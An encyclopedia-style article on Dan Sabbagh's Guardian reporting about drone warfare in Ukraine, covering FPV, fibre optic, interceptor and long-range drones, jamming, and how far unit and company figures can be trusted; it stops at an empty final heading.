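# Dan Sabbagh's Guardian reporting on drone warfare and AI-enabled drones in Ukraine

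## Who Dan Sabbagh is and what a reader needs to know about the drones

Dan Sabbagh, born in 1971, is a British journalist and the defence and security editor of the Guardian, a London daily newspaper. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and much of Sabbagh's recent reporting on the war is about drones, which are uncrewed aircraft, many of them small and cheap. Both armies use them to watch the front, to attack soldiers and vehicles, and to strike targets hundreds of miles behind it. Sabbagh also reports on the use of artificial intelligence in drones, some of which now carry software that can follow a target without a pilot's help.

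Sabbagh covered business, media and politics before defence. He was telecoms correspondent and then media editor of the Times, joined the Guardian in 2010, and ran its national news desk for four years until 2017, when he returned to reporting as an associate editor at Westminster. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported his move to the defence post alongside Jessica Elgot's promotion to chief political correspondent. He probably moved in early 2019, rather than January 2018 as is sometimes stated, because he spent all of 2018 at Westminster covering the Brexit negotiations.

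For his drone reports, Sabbagh visits units in bunkers, barracks or workshops and talks to the people who build, fly or direct the drones. The photographer Julia Kochetova joins him on some trips. He identifies most soldiers by their unit and a first name or call sign (a nickname used on the radio), and gives full names mainly for senior officers. He reports their accounts alongside official statements and the views of analysts outside the army.

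### The dispatches

Most of the material comes from three of his reports. The first, *They cannot be jammed* (The Guardian, 23 April 2025), describes a secret workshop in the Kharkiv area of north-east Ukraine, where about 20 people from the Achilles regiment, a specialist drone unit, were assembling FPV drones by the hundred. An FPV ("first person view") drone is a small craft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera. It usually carries explosives on a one-way flight. The workshop had begun to make a version that trails a fibre optic cable and so needs no radio.

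*It is a war of drones now* followed in September 2025, reported from the Pokrovsk sector of the Donetsk region, one of the most heavily contested parts of the eastern front. The third report ran in print on 17 December 2025 as *We feel joy we killed our enemy*. For it, Sabbagh sat with the 423rd drone battalion in a log-lined bunker east of the city of Zaporizhzhia and watched a soldier monitor the crews on a stretch of front that had given way the month before.

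Other drone reports under his name include:

- **4 January 2025:** *We're like snipers* (2025), from a barracks workshop of the Khyzhak brigade, on how drone crews had begun to replace gunfights.
- **July 2026:** a report on Fire Point, the Ukrainian company behind many of the long-range drones and missiles that hit Russia.
- **August 2026:** a news story on one of Ukraine's largest waves of drone attacks on Russia.
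- **August 2026:** an analysis of a drone carrying explosives that turned up at Leipzig airport, close to Ukrainian cargo planes.

The credit to Sabbagh for the three 2026 items is less certain than for the rest. It rests on *Dan Sabbagh*, a profile on the media database journalist.net, which also credits him with several live blogs and a feature about a documentary film that he seems unlikely to have written. Other Guardian reporters cover the same subject. Luke Harding wrote *This is where democracy beats totalitarianism* (2026), on the Ukrainian drone force that attacks Russia and Russian-occupied territory.

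### Kinds of drone

The screen in the bunker near Zaporizhzhia showed video from three of the main types of drone at once. Dmytro, the 33-year-old soldier in front of it, could choose from perhaps a dozen feeds on Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield information system. Sabbagh noted that the grainy pictures came from FPV drones, while the clearer ones, which displayed height and speed, came from Mavics. One feed came from a bomber and showed its remaining munitions in green.

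The Mavic is a folding camera drone with four rotors that the Chinese company DJI sells to hobbyists and film-makers. Soldiers use it mainly for reconnaissance. It hovers, finds people and vehicles, observes strikes on them, and flies home. An FPV drone also has four rotors, but it is faster, more crudely built, and cheap enough that it normally isn't expected to return. The Guardian reported that a conventional one from the Achilles workshop could cost $400 without the explosive. A bomber drone is a larger machine with several rotors that drops its load from above and flies back, so its crew can use it many times.

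Long-range drones look more like small aeroplanes, with fixed wings and an engine. They carry explosives to cities, refineries and factories far from the front. Russia's best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it now makes itself under the name Geran. Ukraine's include Fire Point's FP-1 and FP-2, which are made of plywood, plastic and carbon fibre. The NPR report *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a Fire Point drone that resembled a miniature jet, which soldiers unloaded from a truck beside a field.

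A long-range drone has usually flown to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, with no pilot watching. This difference from FPV drones is fading. In *Very difficult to defeat*, Moroziuk (October 2026) reported that Russia was mounting cameras on long-range attack drones and connecting them through mesh networks, in which each drone can relay radio signals to the next. The footage they send back from above Kyiv resembles what FPV pilots see at the front.

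Interceptor drones are built to destroy other drones in the air. The Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026) classes them as FPV drones too, though the pilot chases an aircraft instead of a truck or a soldier. Ground drones are remote-controlled vehicles on wheels or tracks. They most often haul ammunition and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back along routes where a driver would be an easy target.

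### The two radio links

An FPV pilot works from a cellar or dugout, wearing goggles and holding a controller with two small sticks. Two separate radio links connect the pilot and drone. One sends the pilot's stick movements to the drone as commands to climb, turn or speed up, and the other sends the camera's picture back to the goggles.

The video and command links can fail separately. A pilot who loses the video cannot see where the drone is heading, even if it still responds to commands, and a pilot who loses the command link cannot control the drone, even if the picture is still clear. Either failure usually wastes the drone.

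Terrain is one cause, because at the frequencies most of these drones use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, and hills, buildings and trees weaken or block them. A drone high in the air may have a clear line to the pilot's antenna, but as it descends towards a target, the ground and treetops come between them. The link is therefore often worst in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it. Capt Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles regiment, told the Guardian that trees cut off a regular drone unless there is a "re-transmitter" nearby to relay the signal.

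Distance also weakens the signal between pilot and drone. In open air, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a quarter of it arrives at twice the range and a ninth at three times the range. A faint signal can still be usable if it stands out from the background noise.

A jammer raises that noise by broadcasting on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the intended signal. It does not have to decode the pilot's commands or take control of the drone. Distance helps the defender, because a drone nearing its target is far from its pilot and may be very close to a jammer.

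No jammer blocks every frequency, though, and crews switch to ones the other side is not yet blocking. UnHerd found that control and video frequencies often change weekly. In the BBC's *Ukraine thrown into war's bleak future as drones open new battlefront*, a reporter travelled in a car with equipment that blocked roughly three-quarters of the frequencies drones used. The equipment offered no protection from the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that flies on its own once someone has marked its target.

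Long-range drones that fly to set coordinates don't need a link to a pilot, but many rely on satellite navigation, which jammers can also block.

The fibre optic cable is one solution to a broken radio link. Another is terminal guidance, in which software takes over steering for the last part of the flight, usually towards a target that a person has already chosen.

### What a visit to the front can establish

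Reporters need the army's consent to visit drone units, and the army can choose which units they meet and what they see. Many locations stay secret. The Guardian described the location of the drone workshop in its report only as an urban site in the north-east, and Michigan Public described its launch site as an undisclosed location in eastern Ukraine. Soldiers also barred photographs of some of the equipment Sabbagh saw, so readers have only his description of it. These rules protect lives, since a recognisable building in a picture could lead to a missile strike, but they also make it very hard for a second reporter to check the first one's account.

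Shared first names add to the difficulty. The man who showed the Guardian round the Achilles workshop and the man at the screen near Zaporizhzhia eight months later were both called Dmytro, and readers can tell them apart only by their units.

Within those limits, Sabbagh can see on a visit that a drone exists, how workers assemble it and what a crew has on its screens. His evidence for totals and success rates is weaker, because he depends on people who have an interest in the answer. A drone unit that reports many kills looks effective to its commanders and to the state, which by April 2025 was supplying a growing share of the army's drones. That month Gen Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's chief military commander, reported that drones had engaged and destroyed "77,000 enemy targets". The Guardian only attributed the number to him, and it could hardly have done more. An FPV drone's camera is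 destroyed with the drone, so its video ends at impact. Someone else has to confirm the result, typically with a Mavic overhead, and two crews can count the same hit.

Individual tallies have the same problem. The interceptor pilot the Kyiv Independent interviewed near Kostiantynivka had brought down more than 60 Russian drones in a year "by his own estimates". Russia has its own reasons to overcount. Its authorities claimed 1,478 interceptions during the August 2026 attack on Moscow and other regions, and experts warned that such figures may be too high, according to the summary of the story in *Dan Sabbagh*.

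Drone makers have products to sell, and a story can depend heavily on their claims, as the Guardian's reporting on Fire Point shows. The company's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, told the Guardian in July 2026 that it was building about 100 Flamingo cruise missiles a month and "hundreds per day" of its FP-1 and FP-2 drones. She said every deep strike she knew of in recent months had involved its products. The Guardian had visited one factory the previous December and seen dozens of men assembling drones, which confirms a working production line but not the output of 83 factories in Ukraine and another in Denmark.

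The company also has a lot of public money at stake. Military Times' *Ukraine's top strike drone maker moves into ballistic missile defense* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that Fire Point, formerly a film and television casting agency, held more than $1 billion in government deals that year. It had also been mentioned in leaked recordings tied to Timur Mindich, a businessman caught up in Ukraine's corruption scandal. Terekh's numbers could still be right, but they are a supplier's claims about itself.

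At the Achilles workshop, Dmytro said fibre optic drones made up about a tenth of output. The Guardian checked this against the estimates of analysts such as Samuel Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, and they agreed. This makes the figure more reliable than Dmytro's word alone, but the agreement is not fully independent because analysts abroad draw partly on what units and official channels publish.

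Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more persuasive. Fedorenko had every reason to praise his own side but conceded that Russia was "well ahead of us" in fibre optic drones. Near Zaporizhzhia, Kostya, the captain who commanded Dmytro, told Sabbagh that in such open country losing one height could force a retreat of several kilometres. Sabbagh also reported that a tired territorial defence brigade had lost about six miles there to an attack that caught it unprepared. If the army had wanted only flattering coverage, it would have kept him away from that sector.

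Sabbagh visits Ukrainian units, and his information about Russian crews comes from Telegram channels, analysts and the Ukrainians who fight them. One video from a Russian military channel, for instance, showed a fibre optic drone flying a few centimetres above the ground to hit a Ukrainian howitzer inside a barn. The video is good evidence that such a strike was possible, but it doesn't show how many drones missed, snagged their cable or hit nothing of value, and neither army has much reason to publish its failures.

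Dates also matter because conditions change quickly in this war, where a radio frequency may stay usable for only a week. The $400 drone price and Fedorenko's judgement about Russia's lead both date from April 2025.

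## How attack drones changed the fighting at the front and deep inside Russia

In September 2025, Sabbagh wrote about the Da Vinci Wolves, a Ukrainian battalion with its own jamming team that was holding part of the line near Pokrovsk. Cheap attack drones had by then changed how soldiers there moved, ate and reached a hospital. The battalion said the kill zone, the belt behind the front line where drones can find and hit people and vehicles, was 12 to 14 km deep. The FPV drones responsible cost about $500 each and flew at up to 60mph. At that speed a drone covers 14 km in roughly nine minutes, so one launched after a truck is spotted may still reach the truck before it gets clear.

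Russian infantry had responded by infiltrating one at a time, because a lone man on foot is hard to see from the air and a drone crew has to find and chase each one separately. Ukrainian soldiers had largely stopped driving near the front. They carried supplies forward on foot or sent them by ground drones such as the Termit, a tracked carrier that costs about $12,000, as much as 24 FPV drones. An army can replace a Termit more easily than a driver, but the journey is still slow. The battalion described one evacuation that took almost 20 hours, longer than many badly wounded people can wait for surgery.

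Other reporters heard similar accounts around Pokrovsk. A Ukrainian reconnaissance officer told DW, the German broadcaster, in November that most units were advancing on foot, some for dozens of kilometres. DW put the depth of the "death zone" at 20 km. Journalists from Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, spent two weeks with units in the Donbas for a report that the Pulitzer Center published. They found that the kill zone was spreading beyond the 15 km soldiers had previously used to define it, and that heavy bomber drones were carrying supplies to the front.

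These depths differ partly because the zone has no fixed edge. One officer might measure it to the farthest point a drone has hit, another to the point where driving becomes too dangerous. Larger drones reach much farther than FPVs. By January 2026 Russian drones were attacking supply traffic up to 100 km behind the front, including vehicles on a major highway, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

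### The 423rd battalion's count

The 423rd drone battalion, which Sabbagh visited for his December 2025 report, used a "mother drone" to extend the range of its FPVs. The mother drone carries a smaller attack drone part of the way and releases it, so the smaller one saves its battery for the last stretch. The battalion said this doubled the range from 9 miles (about 14 km) to 18. Another unit, on a different part of the front, also put the range of an ordinary FPV at about 9 miles.

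The drones' range did not help their crews in fog, which Russian attackers used as cover. Even a battalion with a dozen video feeds could see little when fog obscured every camera.

The crews also talked about killing, and one remark, "We feel joy we killed our enemy", became the report's headline, but they spoke of exhaustion too. Ukraine awards units points for kills. Units submit video of their strikes and can exchange the points for more drones and equipment. The video provides some proof, which is better than relying on a commander's word, but the rewards also give units a reason to claim as much as the video will support.

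The 423rd reported 418 kills in November, while its commander said it destroyed "one and half battalions" a month. A Russian motor rifle battalion has about 500 soldiers at full strength, so one and a half would be around 750. The two figures could both be right if the commander was including the wounded, or if he meant depleted battalions of about 280 soldiers each. The monthly count is the better figure to use because it is specific, though it is still the unit's own.

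### Sixteen missions per casualty

National figures allow a rougher check. A British estimate put Russian casualties, killed and wounded together, at 1,033 a day. Gen Syrskyi attributed 60% of casualties to drones and said Ukrainian crews flew about 10,000 missions a day. Over a 30-day month:

- **Casualties from drones:** 1,033 × 0.6 × 30 is about 18,600.
- **Drone missions:** 10,000 × 30 is 300,000.
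- **Missions per casualty:** 300,000 ÷ 18,600 is about 16.

Syrskyi's missions include reconnaissance flights, which are not meant to hit anything, and attacks on equipment, so we can't conclude that one drone in 16 hits its target. An FPV that destroys an empty truck or a radio mast has hit its target without adding to the casualty count. Two drones may also hit the same soldier, and a single bomb may wound several.

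The inputs are uncertain too. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys 200,000 drones monthly to counter 5-to-1 Russian infantry advantage* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that would imply about 11 drones per casualty. The Australian Army Research Centre put Ukrainian production at 4.5 million FPVs a year by 2025, or 375,000 a month, which would be about 20 per casualty if crews used them all. So 300,000 missions a month is plausible, but the ratio could be much higher or lower than 16. British intelligence has also often based its casualty averages on Ukrainian military reports. If it did so here, all three inputs come largely from the Ukrainian side.

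### The case that drones decide less than they seem to

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives one of the few published counts of how often FPV drones hit their targets. Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer who became disillusioned with the drones, spent six months as an international volunteer with an FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights in 2024 and 2025. In 43% of sorties, the drone reached the intended target, hit it and exploded. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions that commanders requested but the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference.

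Russian jamming brought down 31% of the sorties. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them taking off, and in roughly a tenth of sorties the drone hit its target but the warhead didn't explode. Few FPVs had cameras that worked in the dark, which lasts 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter. Wind, rain, snow and fog also grounded them.

Jajcay also questioned what the hits achieved, since most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already struck. In fewer than 10% of sorties, an FPV did something no other weapon could have done. A sortie cost about $500 and a mortar shell less than $100, so he advised NATO armies to invest in well-trained mortar crews first.

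The price comparison is incomplete because Jajcay did not report how many mortar shells a crew needs to hit one target. At $500 a sortie and a 43% hit rate, an FPV costs about $1,160 per hit, enough to buy at least 11 shells. If a crew usually needs more shells than that, the FPV is cheaper. Some of the waste he saw was also the fault of commanders who used drones for jobs suited to mortars, not of the drones themselves. In a later article, Jajcay accepted that FPVs can be "particularly devastating" against targets that mortars struggle to hit, such as moving vehicles and soldiers inside bunkers.

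Jajcay's experience also comes from only one team, which flew only radio-controlled drones, and he could not recall a strike beyond mortar range. The Da Vinci Wolves described a kill zone of 12 to 14 km, about twice as far as a typical heavy mortar can fire. By then, fibre optic drones, which jammers cannot cut off, had also become more common. But Sabbagh's reporting supports Jajcay on weather and lost signals. The fog near Zaporizhzhia hid attackers from one of Ukraine's dedicated drone battalions, and Fedorenko, the Achilles commander, had said that trees could block a drone's radio link.

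Glide bombs do damage that FPVs cannot. They are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance, and aircraft can release them from well behind the front. An expert quoted in RUSI's *‘New levels of misery’ for Ukraine’s soldiers as diplomatic wrangling drags on* (2025), a notice from the London defence institute about a Guardian article, described a sharp increase in Russia's use of them alongside the growth in FPVs. In Rodynske, 15 km north of Pokrovsk, reporters for the BBC's *The terrifying new weapon changing the war in Ukraine* saw that one 250kg glide bomb had torn through the town's main administrative building and brought down three residential blocks. By Jajcay's account, an FPV carries at most 1.5kg of explosive, enough to kill people in a room but not to bring down the building.

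Ukraine also relies on drones partly because it is short of soldiers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian infantry outnumbered Ukrainian infantry five to one near Pokrovsk, where the Ukrainians mainly fought attackers who got past the drones. A thinly held line works only while drone operators can see the attackers. The tired brigade in Sabbagh's December report lost its six miles near Zaporizhzhia even with a drone battalion in the sector. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* warns that over-reliance on drones is causing Ukraine's forces significant problems, although it also says drones are increasingly critical to their defence.

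Drones also stop supplies, so counting kills can understate their effect. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* that months of Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply routes did more than any other factor to open the way into Pokrovsk, which at least 250 Russian soldiers had entered by late October 2025. Such a campaign can work even when most drones miss, if drivers stop using the road. The Da Vinci Wolves had described much the same problem to Sabbagh weeks earlier, when they told him they moved everything on foot or by ground drone. Russia also used glide bombs in the wider campaign, so its advance was not due to drones alone.

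By mid-2026 the pressure had eased. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an expert from the institute described Russian attacks as faltering and intermittent. He credited this partly to better use of drones, but "much more" to how Ukraine had learned to combine them with infantry and artillery. That seems the most convincing account of both years. Drones make movement near the front very dangerous, but an army still needs enough soldiers to hold the ground, and heavier weapons for use in fog and against buildings.

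### From Saransk to the refineries

Sabbagh's April 2025 workshop report also described a Ukrainian attack on Optic Fiber Systems, a factory in Saransk about 400 miles from the border, to disrupt the supply of fibre for Russia's fibre optic drones. The factory was the only one of its kind in Russia, and the extent of the damage was unclear.

The Insider's *Ukrainian forces strike Saransk plant* reported that analysts at a Ukrainian Telegram channel had matched images of a strike on the night of 5 April to a fiber optic plant in Saransk. Local officials confirmed only that drones had attacked "one of the enterprises". A second strike followed on 7 May. The regional authorities banned pictures of the aftermath, and The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Russian fiber optic plant in Saransk* (2025) could not verify the reports.

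In February 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia Forced to Rely on Chinese Optical Fiber Imports* cited Leonid Konik, the head of a Russian telecoms consultancy, as saying the plant had not worked since the strikes. It had made about 4 million km of fibre a year. Ukranews' *Russia has shortage of optical fiber* reported that Ukrainian intelligence expected no restart before the end of 2027.

The Saransk strike was a clear success against the factory itself, but it had much less effect on the supply of drones because China filled the gap. Russia bought nearly 60 million km of fibre in 2025, about 15 times what the plant had produced in a year. The price importers paid for a common type of fibre rose from 16 yuan per kilometre in early 2025 to 40 yuan in January 2026. Saransk can explain only part of that increase, since military demand and the construction of AI data centres were pushing up prices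 worldwide. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine said in *Stocks ending, production at a standstill* that the plant had covered 30–40% of Russian demand. That share is hard to reconcile with Russia's purchases in 2025, though it may describe an earlier market, before the army began to use fibre on a large scale.

The refinery campaign also raises the question of how quickly Russia can recover. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, measured the campaign using videos that volunteers had matched to exact locations. Its analysts grouped nearby reports into single strikes and left out everything within 100 km of Ukrainian-held territory. They found an average of 35 strikes a month on Russia in 2025 and 32 a month in the first part of 2026, about a third of them on oil sites. But the median range doubled, from 400 km in May 2025 to 800 km in May 2026.

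The damage to Russian refineries peaked in mid-September 2025, when 1.6 million barrels a day of refining capacity was out of action. By late October that figure was back to normal, even though the strikes continued. Operators had learned to repair units quickly or bring spare ones into use.

The law firm Steptoe's *Ukraine’s Kinetic Sanctions Against Russian Energy Infrastructure Add New Pressure* gives a very different impression, counting 194 successful hits on Russian energy targets in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as a year before. The multiple is high in large part because the starting point was low, which works out at about 18 hits in the first half of 2025. A moratorium on strikes against infrastructure also covered part of that year. Meduza's method can count a mass raid on a city as one strike, so it would not show an increase in the number of drones per attack.

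Events after Meduza's analysis suggest that the strikes were hurting Russia more by the summer. PBS's *Ukraine’s drone assault ignites major Russian oil refinery* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin acknowledged a "certain deficit" of fuel for the first time on 28 June. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine’s drones reach Siberia, exposing Russia’s energy vulnerability* reported that drones then reached Russia's largest refinery, at Omsk in Siberia, nearly 1,500 miles from Ukrainian-held territory. Fire Point, the company Sabbagh profiled that July, said the drones used there could fly 2,100 miles.

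A Ukrainian involved in the long-range drone missions, known as Fidel, said in a late 2025 report in Arab News that fewer than 30% of the drones reached even the target area. Some attacks kill civilians. A Ukrainian drone attack on the oil city of Nizhnekamsk on 10 August 2026 killed 13 people and injured 78, according to local authorities cited in PBS's *Ukrainian drone attack on oil hub deep inside Russia kills 13* (2026). Russian strikes on Ukraine have killed more than 16,000 civilians since the invasion, by the United Nations' count.

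Ukraine also targets supplies on their way to the front. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research organisation quoted in Axios' *Ukraine proves it can hit Russia almost anywhere* (2026), called the 2026 campaign "classic air interdiction", meaning attacks on an enemy's supplies and transport before they reach the battle. A Washington think tank quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Ukraine says drones hit Russian refinery as long-range strikes escalate* (2026) judged that the medium-range strikes had weakened Russian offensives and probably helped Ukraine advance.

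In October 2026 Ukrainian drones also began hitting data centres. They struck one in Sasovo that belongs to the technology company Yandex. The site houses two of Yandex's supercomputers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center in Russia, sparking fire* (2026) reported that Yandex confirmed the strike and a complete shutdown of the site. Six days later, The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) reported an attack on a data centre that the state lender Sberbank was building in the Saratov region.

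## How each side tries to stop drones: jamming, cable and interceptors

When Sabbagh visited the Da Vinci Wolves near Pokrovsk in September 2025, a soldier known as Shoni led the battalion's team that tried to stop Russian FPV drones before they arrived.

### Shoni's jamming team

The team first intercepted the video that a Russian drone was sending to its pilot. The drone broadcasts its video by radio, so a receiver tuned to the same frequency can pick it up. Intercepting the video also shows the team which frequency to block. The team then worked out where the drone was and used radio noise to block its link.

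The team claimed a success rate of 70%, and Sabbagh reported a similar rate for Russian jamming of Ukrainian drones. But the balance can change quickly, and it reversed after artillery destroyed jammers. A jammer has to broadcast strongly to work, which reveals its position to anyone listening for the signal.

Sabbagh also gave a figure of 30 to 35 drones a day, which could be either the number jammed or the total. If the team jammed 30 to 35 a day, that was 70% of about 43 to 50, and 13 to 15 got through. If 30 to 35 was the total, 9 to 11 got through. Either way, a battalion whose jammers were working well still faced at least nine unjammed drones a day, though some of those would have missed or failed to explode.

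The 70% is the team's own estimate. Jajcay, the former volunteer who kept statistics on his FPV team's flights, lost only 31% of sorties to Russian jamming. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because he counted every sortie, including any that never came near a jammer. Russian jamming had also become heavy in places by late 2025. In the Pulitzer Center's *Killzone Donbas* (2025), a Ukrainian drone crew commander complained that frequencies that still worked were hard to find.

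Russia can also send more drones. A bomber pilot in the same report said 350 FPVs had flown in one day over a 10 km stretch of the road from Pokrovsk to Bilytske. If all of them used radio and jammers stopped 70%, about 105 would still have got through.

### Fibre optic drones

Jamming doesn't work on drones controlled through fibre optic cable, a thin glass thread that carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture as light instead of radio. The Achilles workshop that Sabbagh visited in April 2025 was building these drones with a cylinder about the size of a forearm under the frame, which held 10 km or even 20 km of cable. The drones send out no radio signal for a team like Shoni's to intercept, so defenders may not know about one until they see or hear it.

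The cable also lets a drone go where a radio signal would fade. Fedorenko, the Achilles commander, told the Guardian that experienced pilots could fly very low and between forest trees. Tree-lined supply roads had been safer before these drones arrived. An engineer from another Ukrainian unit, known as Moderator, told Suspilne's reporters about his unit's first successful flight, in which a fibre optic drone flew into a pipe where two Russian soldiers were hiding. A Mavic had dropped a grenade nearby but couldn't reach inside, and a radio-controlled drone would have lost its signal so close to the ground.

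The cable doubled the price of a drone from about $400 to $800, not counting the explosive. Ten kilometres of it weighed 1.2 to 1.4kg, nearly as much as the heaviest explosive charge that Jajcay said an FPV could carry. A 20km coil would weigh 2.4 to 2.8kg, so a drone with one has to be larger or carry a smaller charge.

The weight also changes how the drone handles. Dmytro, who showed Sabbagh round the workshop, expected each pilot to have five or six failed missions while learning. If each failure destroyed a drone, that would cost $4,000 to $4,800 per pilot. Dust on the cable's connector could also cut off the video or the controls, and this was still a problem at the end of the year. Moderator was giving crews a special pencil to clean the connectors. His crews might walk for between a few hours and three days to reach their position, so a drone that would not fly when they got there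 was a serious loss.

The drones still made up only about a tenth of the workshop's output. Fedorenko attributed Russia's lead largely to better access to cable. Russian forces had used the drones heavily in their counterattack in Kursk, the Russian border region where Ukraine had seized territory in 2024. Experts believed the drones had helped Russia retake most of that territory by March 2025.

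Oleksii, a combat medic in Pokrovsk, said that evacuating wounded soldiers in daylight had already been very difficult, and that with cable-guided drones it was now "just not happening". His account is more persuasive than a drone unit's count of hits, because he had no record to promote. It also shows how a few drones can have a large effect, because drivers who had relied on a jammer could no longer assume that it would protect them.

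Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, said armies were using fibre optic drones as a first wave against jammers, to clear the way for ordinary radio-controlled FPVs. That seems a sensible use of a drone that costs twice as much, because destroying the jammers responsible for a 70% jamming rate would make the cheaper drones that follow much more effective.

### Nets, and attempts to cut the cable

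The simplest defence is netting, which soldiers hang between trees or poles along supply roads to entangle a drone and its cable. It works equally well against radio drones. By December 2025 it had spread far enough behind the front that a woman in the Donetsk region was leading her cows to pasture under it. The nets need constant repair, and those along the main roads into Kostiantynivka, a city under heavy attack, were hanging in grey shreds.

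Some crews had followed a cable back to its launch position and attacked the pilots there. Sabbagh doubted that this worked often, since both sides were building more fibre optic drones. Ukraine was also looking for ways to cut or burn the cable in flight. "I will tell you it's very strong, but we are working on it," Fedorenko told him.

Akim, who operates ground drones near Kostiantynivka, said a pickup with a jammer could once drive into the city. That was no longer possible because of fibre optic drones and "waiting" drones, which land beside a road until a vehicle comes. His brigade now sent in ground drones instead of drivers.

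### How far fibre optic drones have spread

Fibre optic drones had become routine by the end of 2025. Russian factories were mass-producing them for units such as Rubikon, an elite drone force, and their coils could easily reach 25 km, compared with the 10 or 20 km Sabbagh had seen in April. Ukraine had been catching up, and in April President Volodymyr Zelensky had already counted more than 20 new certified models and 11 Ukrainian producers. Suspilne's reporters found that the drones had "simply added new challenges" rather than replacing radio-controlled ones.

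Neither army publishes how many of its drones are fibre optic, so there is no good figure for late 2026 to compare with the workshop's figure of a tenth. Russia bought nearly 60 million km of fibre in 2025. Much of it was presumably for telephone and internet networks, but a tenth of it would be enough for 300,000 coils of 20 km. A shortage of fibre is therefore unlikely to have limited Russia's use of these drones, even after the Saransk strikes. The evidence supports only the broader conclusion that fibre optic drones are now a standard weapon on both sides and that radio-controlled drones are still widely used.

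### The Arbalet

Another way to stop a drone is to fly another drone into it. Sabbagh met two pilots, Buhan and Daos, who did this with the Arbalet, an interceptor drone that costs about $500, roughly the price of an ordinary FPV. They targeted Russian reconnaissance drones, which search for soldiers and vehicles that artillery or attack drones can then hit. Bringing down a reconnaissance drone can prevent several attacks, even if it carries no explosive.

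The Arbalet's price and record against reconnaissance drones can't show how well interceptors protect cities from Shaheds. A reconnaissance drone may circle over the same part of the front for hours, so a crew that misses it may get another chance. A Shahed carries a large warhead and passes once on its way to a city, often at night, and the pilot has only a few minutes to find it and catch up.

A few crews did both. Ukrainska Pravda's *Downing Shaheds as a hobby* (2025) describes pilots from a unit called Signum who had shot down 22 Shaheds in a little over a month, five of them in one night, in what they called their "free time". On the night the reporters watched, two Shaheds got past them and dozens more flew by outside their area. Even a skilled crew can defend only the area within its reach, so a country as large as Ukraine needs a great many crews.

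### Why Ukraine needed a cheap way to stop Shaheds

In the Guardian's *The Shahed blitz* (2025), Jack Watling, a military expert at RUSI, compared the Shahed to the T-34, the tank that Soviet factories mass-produced in the Second World War. Ukraine could not keep using missiles against drones made in such numbers. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, about an interceptor that Britain and Ukraine developed together, describes Shahed strikes as using up expensive missiles at an unsustainable rate.

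Machine guns are cheap but have a short range. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) found that mobile teams armed with them shot down only a small share of their targets. In September 2025, one team in the Dnipropetrovsk region shot down 18 Gerberas, which are smaller and simpler Russian drones. Its commander said the team mostly hit Gerberas because Gerans were hard to reach.

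Interceptor drones made it much cheaper to shoot down attack drones. A Reuters report in Dawn (2026) put the price of a Shahed drone at $50,000 to $100,000 and that of a PAC-3, a missile for the American Patriot system, at up to $4 million. The Ukrainian company SkyFall charges the army about $1,000 for its P1-SUN interceptor. PAC-3s are too expensive for Ukraine to fire at hundreds of drones a night, and Patriot crews mostly save them for incoming missiles anyway.

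In Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026), the commander of an interceptor crew in the Kharkiv region said that using 50 interceptors on one Shahed would be "worth it". At SkyFall's price, 50 interceptors cost $50,000, about the same as the cheapest Shahed, so he was right on cost alone, even without counting the power station or block of flats that the Shahed might have hit.

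SkyFall's spokesperson said the company could build up to 50,000 interceptors a month, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), but this is the company's own claim about capacity, not actual output. A manager at Odd Systems, which supplies cameras for a rival interceptor, said in the same report that there would be enough drones for foreign buyers and that training their crews was the essential part. He also had a product to sell, but Ukraine's experience supports his point about training. It had about a thousand interceptor crews by April 2026, and each needed pilots who could find a small dark aircraft at night and hit it.

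### The gains of early 2026

Interceptors accounted for 70% of the drones shot down in and around Kyiv in February 2026, according to Ukraine's military. The figure doesn't show how many drones got through, and it covers only the Kyiv area, which has some of the country's strongest defences.

Use of interceptor drones then grew quickly. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi's *A war of drones* (2026) found that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% between February and March. In May, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said interceptors' success rate against Shaheds had doubled in four months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Interceptor Drones Double Kill Rate as Shahed Attacks Rise 35%* (2026). Altman's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* (2026) reported that more than 150 companies were making interceptors by then.

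In spring the defence minister put the overall interception rate for Shaheds at about 90%, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Pushes Shahed Interceptions Toward 90% as Russia Fields Faster Drones*, an automated news summary. It also reported that Russia had launched about 6,500 long-range drones the month before and that more than 1,000 had struck targets, which means the interception rate that month was at most 85%. An improvement to 90% is plausible, but about 650 drones a month would still get through if Russia kept launching at the same pace.

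### Jet-powered Gerans

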